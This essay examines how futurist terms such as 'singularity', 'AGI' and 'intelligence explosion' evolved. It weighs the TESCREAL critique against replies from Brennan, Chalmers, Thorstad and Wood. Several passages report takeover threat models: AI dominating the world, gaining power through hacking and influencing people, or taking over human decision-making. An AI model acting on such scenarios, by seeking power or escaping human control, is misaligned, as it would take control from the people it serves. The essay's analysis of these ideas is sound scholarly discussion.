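Torres, a former longtermist, argues in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the seven ideologies form "a single entity extended across time", from the late 1980s to the present. The evidence is mostly biographical. Bostrom wrote on the Extropians' mailing list and later helped found longtermism. Goertzel, another former Extropian, popularised the term "AGI" and wrote a cosmist manifesto. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded two organisations that work on risks to human survival. Torres thinks that people who fear AGI and people who want it sooner hope for the same future, in which humans become immortal and spread through space. They disagree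 mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everybody first.

Gebru was more interested in eugenics. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation with Gebru, Torres distinguishes two waves of it. In the first, eugenicists tried to control who had children. In the second, which began with genetic engineering in the 1970s, they hoped to improve people directly. Transhumanism connects the two waves, because some of its early supporters were leading eugenicists, including Julian Huxley, who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru says she was surprised at how direct the link to AGI was when she read Goertzel's early book on the subject and then his manifesto.

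DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the discriminatory attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the movement's members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. The 2026 paper *Whose Safety?* repeats Gebru and Torres's comparison of the movement with Christianity, in which both offer a utopia and an apocalypse. It adds that fear of the apocalypse has mostly made the movement's believers want to build AGI before anyone else does.

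The first premise is well supported for AI risk researchers. The Singularity Institute still exists as MIRI, and Yudkowsky remains one of the best-known people in the field. It is less convincing for "AGI", a term Gubrud had used before Goertzel did. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term became popular among researchers who thought their colleagues had settled for programs that did one task, such as playing chess. They wanted "to try to get back to that original goal" of broadly capable machines. That goal dates from the 1950s, so a person could adopt the term without having heard of Vinge.

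The term "AGI" can still show which group a person belongs to. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on Twitter in August 2022 that AGI had no precise definition and in many ways felt "more like a shibboleth", a word used to tell insiders from outsiders. If he was right, two people who both say "AGI" may belong to the same group without sharing a belief.

### The same claim

Goertzel himself supplied some of the best evidence for the second premise in his 2015 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which has a section headed "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky". He thought Yudkowsky had already put forward all of the book's big ideas in blog posts and on mailing lists. Yudkowsky wrote for young enthusiasts, while Bostrom presented closely related ideas to "the sober, buttoned-down grown-up world".

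Goertzel quotes Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", which begins with the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Once AIs do the research, Yudkowsky reasoned, it will double every two years of *their* working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, but the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, after which speed is infinite. Yudkowsky calculated that this would happen in 2021 and added that he would like to do it sooner. He has since repudiated parts of the essay.

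Bostrom's book contains a similar calculation. He divides the effort that goes into improving a system, which he calls optimization power, by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom gave up the word "singularity", but his model has one in the mathematical sense. In his example, a more intelligent system contributes more effort to its own improvement, and the difficulty of improving it falls in proportion as its intelligence rises. Its growth rate therefore increases roughly with the square of its intelligence. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives the results: intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

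According to the EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion* entry, people sometimes call an intelligence explosion a technological singularity. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Good, Vinge, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom together for the possibility that self-improvement leads to such an explosion. It discusses this under the question "Will AGI Lead to a Technological Singularity?" and finds little consensus on the answer. In the review, "AGI" means a machine and "singularity" means something the machine might cause, so the newer term doesn't simply replace the older one.

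Fisher and Severini extend the charge to company heads. They point out that Altman wrote of "Moore's Law for everything" in 2021, and that Suleyman, in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, distances himself from the singularity movement but treats exponential progress as inevitable. This description of both men is fair, but Altman and Suleyman kept Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom kept Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Critics who speak of one old belief are therefore combining two.

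The third premise is about reputation. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) says that Kurzweil popularised the idea of superintelligent machines, but that Bostrom "succeeded in legitimizing" the intelligence explosion as a threat. Goertzel saw this as partly an achievement, and compared it to what Chalmers had done in 2010 for the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil. Critics had objected that "intelligence" is too vague a word to support a forecast. Chalmers made the argument more deserving of respect by showing that it holds even if intelligence is a jumble of different abilities, as long as technology can keep improving some of the important ones. But Goertzel complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky prove that terrible outcomes are possible and then talk as if they had proved them likely.

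### What an idea's origin can show

According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), some researchers in AI ethics argue that the influence of the TESCREAL movements undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on aligning AI with human goals. But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Newton spent years on alchemy, and that is no reason to reject his laws of motion. Similarly, the Extropians' hopes don't affect whether a machine can design a better machine.

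An idea's origin does matter when people rely on experts' opinions. If a hundred researchers reach the same forecast independently, their agreement is good evidence, but it is much weaker evidence if they all learned the forecast from the same few websites. Origin also matters for questions about motives. Gebru and Torres ask why companies want AGI and whom they expect to benefit, and the history of a movement can help answer that. That history can't show whether AGI is possible. Nor can it show whether a particular system discriminates against anyone, which researchers can find out by testing the system.

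In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan accepts that the acronym identifies something real. Brennan compares the people it covers to Republicans and Democrats, who agree on much that a medieval peasant would notice, such as choosing leaders by voting. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI is one of the most important technologies for the future.

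Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. The definitions in Torres's Truthdig article make this mistake easy. The article first defines a "TESCREAList" as somebody who endorses most or all of the ideologies, and later as anyone "linked to more than one". A person who gives to malaria charities on the advice of effective altruists and also cares about people born in 500 years could meet the second definition without expecting machines ever to match humans.

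Brennan adds that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. Globaia, which publishes a digest of Gebru and Torres's paper, makes the same point and explains that their claim is about what drives the race to AGI, not what each worker believes. That is a reasonable defence, but Gebru and Torres then have to show how much the ideologies influence decision-makers. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits. A machine that could do most paid work would be enormously valuable, so a company with no interest in immortality or space would still have a reason to build one.

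Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they are longtermists, since most of them expect to be alive then. This is right about the danger but less so about the goal, because somebody who wants digital minds to fill the galaxy and somebody who wants people to go on living much as they do now could agree on every forecast and still disagree about which AI to build.

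The remaining reply is that people can now test the claims one at a time. *the singularity overview and framework* (2012), a philosophy blog post, had already divided the singularity into three theses, including an "Explosion thesis" and an "Unfriendliness thesis", and warned that such a division can hide connections between the parts. The post still used the word "singularity", so separating the claims didn't require new terms, but the newer terms make it easier. For example, a researcher can measure whether a model outperforms accountants without taking a position on an intelligence explosion.

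Some arguments have changed along with the words. Thorstad notes that several recent writers, including Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, argue without assuming explosive self-improvement that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom imagined a system with "cognitive superpowers" that quickly dominates the world. Carlsmith instead considers more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, raising money and influencing people. If Good's claim is the core of the old belief, these writers' arguments no longer depend on it.

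Thorstad points out that dropping it makes their case harder to argue. Slower progress gives rivals and governments more time to react, and a less powerful machine needs a more detailed explanation of how it could destroy humanity, when even deliberately using every nuclear weapon probably wouldn't. He also thought the danger would seem less urgent if it were further off, though that point is weaker now that many forecasters have moved their dates closer. Still, writers who only wanted a more respectable name for the old belief would have had no reason to take on a harder argument.

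### Philosophers who kept the word

Others make nearly the opposite complaint, that something worth keeping disappeared when researchers stopped saying "singularity". If so, philosophy is a good place to look for it, because philosophers kept using the word.

Chalmers used it in 2010 for the intelligence explosion and credited the basic argument to Good. His version has three premises:

1. *Equivalence*: there will be AI at the human level.
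2. *Extension*: if so, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. *Amplification*: if so, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

In his later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers defined a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", which happens because each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. The definition includes greater-than-human intelligence, self-improvement and speed, but not Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee what follows. Chalmers discussed what might follow at some length, asking whether people could upload their minds to computers, whether the uploaded minds would be conscious, and whether they would be the same people.

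The third premise depends on Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that is true, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least another 10% more intelligent, and so on. Chalmers thought that denying this thesis might be the most promising way to resist his argument, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

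In 2024, Thorstad challenged Chalmers's support for the thesis that increases in intelligence bring proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers had argued that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the pattern would continue through many generations of machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability aren't the same thing.

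Thorstad's "singularity hypothesis" has three parts: the general intelligence of artificial agents grows through self-improvement, this growth accelerates for a sustained period, and the result is a fundamental discontinuity in human history. He names Good and Bostrom among its defenders, although neither argued for it under that name. His argument against the hypothesis would be the same if he called it an "intelligence explosion" instead. It therefore also applies to the view of somebody who rejects "the singularity" but expects AI to improve itself to far above the human level within months.

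His argument doesn't apply to everyone who uses the newer terms. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, which is all that most definitions of AGI require. In a footnote, he also sets aside weaker claims about economic growth and says they deserve serious consideration. A person could accept his whole argument and still expect AGI soon and a transformed economy some decades later.

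Thorstad questions whether intelligence could grow as much as the hypothesis requires. If it grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even if it doubled every two years, the increase would take 20 years. Most advocates therefore assume faster than exponential growth, and Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that it would last. One is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Another is that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If engineers could make nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps instantaneous but couldn't speed up the rest, it would run only ten times as fast.

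He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The largest chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear increases in Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Whether machine intelligence has grown linearly or exponentially therefore depends on the scale, and neither side has shown which scale predicts how well a machine can design its successor.

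Thorstad wrote that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". That is harder to accept in late 2026, when Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's progress by a factor of 1.7. An explosion would begin with such a speed-up, but this one is still very far from the thousandfold growth he was writing about, and ideas could run out before then.

### Writers who still use the word

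Some philosophers still include the limit to prediction in their account of the singularity. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the singularity as the sharp turn after machines become superintelligent, when the development of AI is "out of human control and hard to predict".

In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood defines the singularity as an unprecedented discontinuity in human history that begins when AIs become comprehensively more intelligent than people, takes perhaps a decade at most, and has outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee". He keeps the word but acknowledges that it has many other meanings, noting that Singularity University applies it even to digital cameras replacing film.

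Wood also argues that people should act urgently, and he acknowledges that this might seem to conflict with unpredictability. He answers with the example of a terrorist who connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can say when the bomb will explode, but everybody knows that the result will be devastating. The analogy doesn't quite work, because only the bomb's timing is uncertain, whereas Wood's definition makes the effect uncertain. To justify urgency, he also has to assume that some possible outcomes are terrible and that people can do something about them only beforehand. He does hold this, since he expects matters to be "out of human hands" once superintelligence exists.

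The host of the C-Realm Podcast stopped using the word "singularity" after 2007, when he became convinced that the world was running out of oil and that industrial civilisation would collapse before anyone built superintelligent machines. He also disliked the "Nerd Rapture fantasies" attached to the word, such as immortality in a simulated paradise. *I've Started Saying "The Singularity" Without Irony* (2026) explains why he uses it again. He now means the process by which AI takes over most of the thinking that decides what people research, build, finance and govern, and more exactly the point at which AI does more of that thinking than humans do. He thinks the process has begun and that people will recognise the point only after it has passed.

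He doesn't think the singularity guarantees paradise. It "may create abundance without preserving autonomy", because machines might satisfy every harmless wish while deciding which wishes are harmless. His definition names an event, and Soares also found that the newer vocabulary lacked a name for one. But the event is a transfer of control, which people could in principle foresee and whose results they could describe.

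### Should there be a word for what people can't foresee?

None of the main replacement terms includes Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee what follows. Someone can call a system AGI or a superintelligence, or call an economic change transformative, and still believe they know exactly what will happen next. The term "intelligence explosion" doesn't imply Vinge's claim either.

The claim may have disappeared partly because it was never a single claim. In a passage that Yudkowsky's 1996 essay quotes, Vinge described the singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". This modest statement about trends suggests that better models might work. But the same sentence ends with the world passing beyond human understanding, in which case no model would help.

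Wood adds a different idea from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1873 about "singular points" at which a tiny cause has a huge effect, such as a spark that starts a forest fire. Prediction fails at such a point because people can't measure the cause precisely enough. Prediction can fail this way without any superhuman mind, so Maxwell's idea doesn't distinguish AI from wars or epidemics.

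Vinge's distinctive idea is that people can't work out what a much more intelligent mind will do. Yudkowsky has called a narrower version of this "Vingean uncertainty". A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, but can predict that the grandmaster will win. Someone can therefore be very sure of an outcome without foreseeing the methods, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares can claim that superintelligence would kill everybody even though they don't know how it would do so.

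The chess example works because the beginner knows what the grandmaster wants. If people didn't know what a superintelligence wanted, they couldn't predict its moves or the result. Wood expects its motives to be as hard for people to understand as human motives are for dogs and cats. Anyone who agrees with him should distrust both confident predictions of extinction and Kurzweil's detailed descriptions of life after 2045.

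This claim deserves a name because it affects what people should do. If they can foresee the main problems, they can prepare for each one, as Forethought recommends. If they can't, it makes more sense to avoid irreversible steps and keep as many options open as possible. "Singularity" is no longer a good name for the claim, because Chalmers and Thorstad leave unpredictability out of their definitions and Kurzweil thinks people can overcome it by merging with machines. "Vingean uncertainty" is more exact, but few people outside the field would recognise it.

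The claim is also difficult to test. The AI researchers who expected machines to wire houses before solving famous mathematical problems were wrong because they misjudged ordinary technical progress, as forecasters often do. No superhuman intelligence was involved, so a surprise of that kind is poor evidence that events have passed the limit Vinge described.
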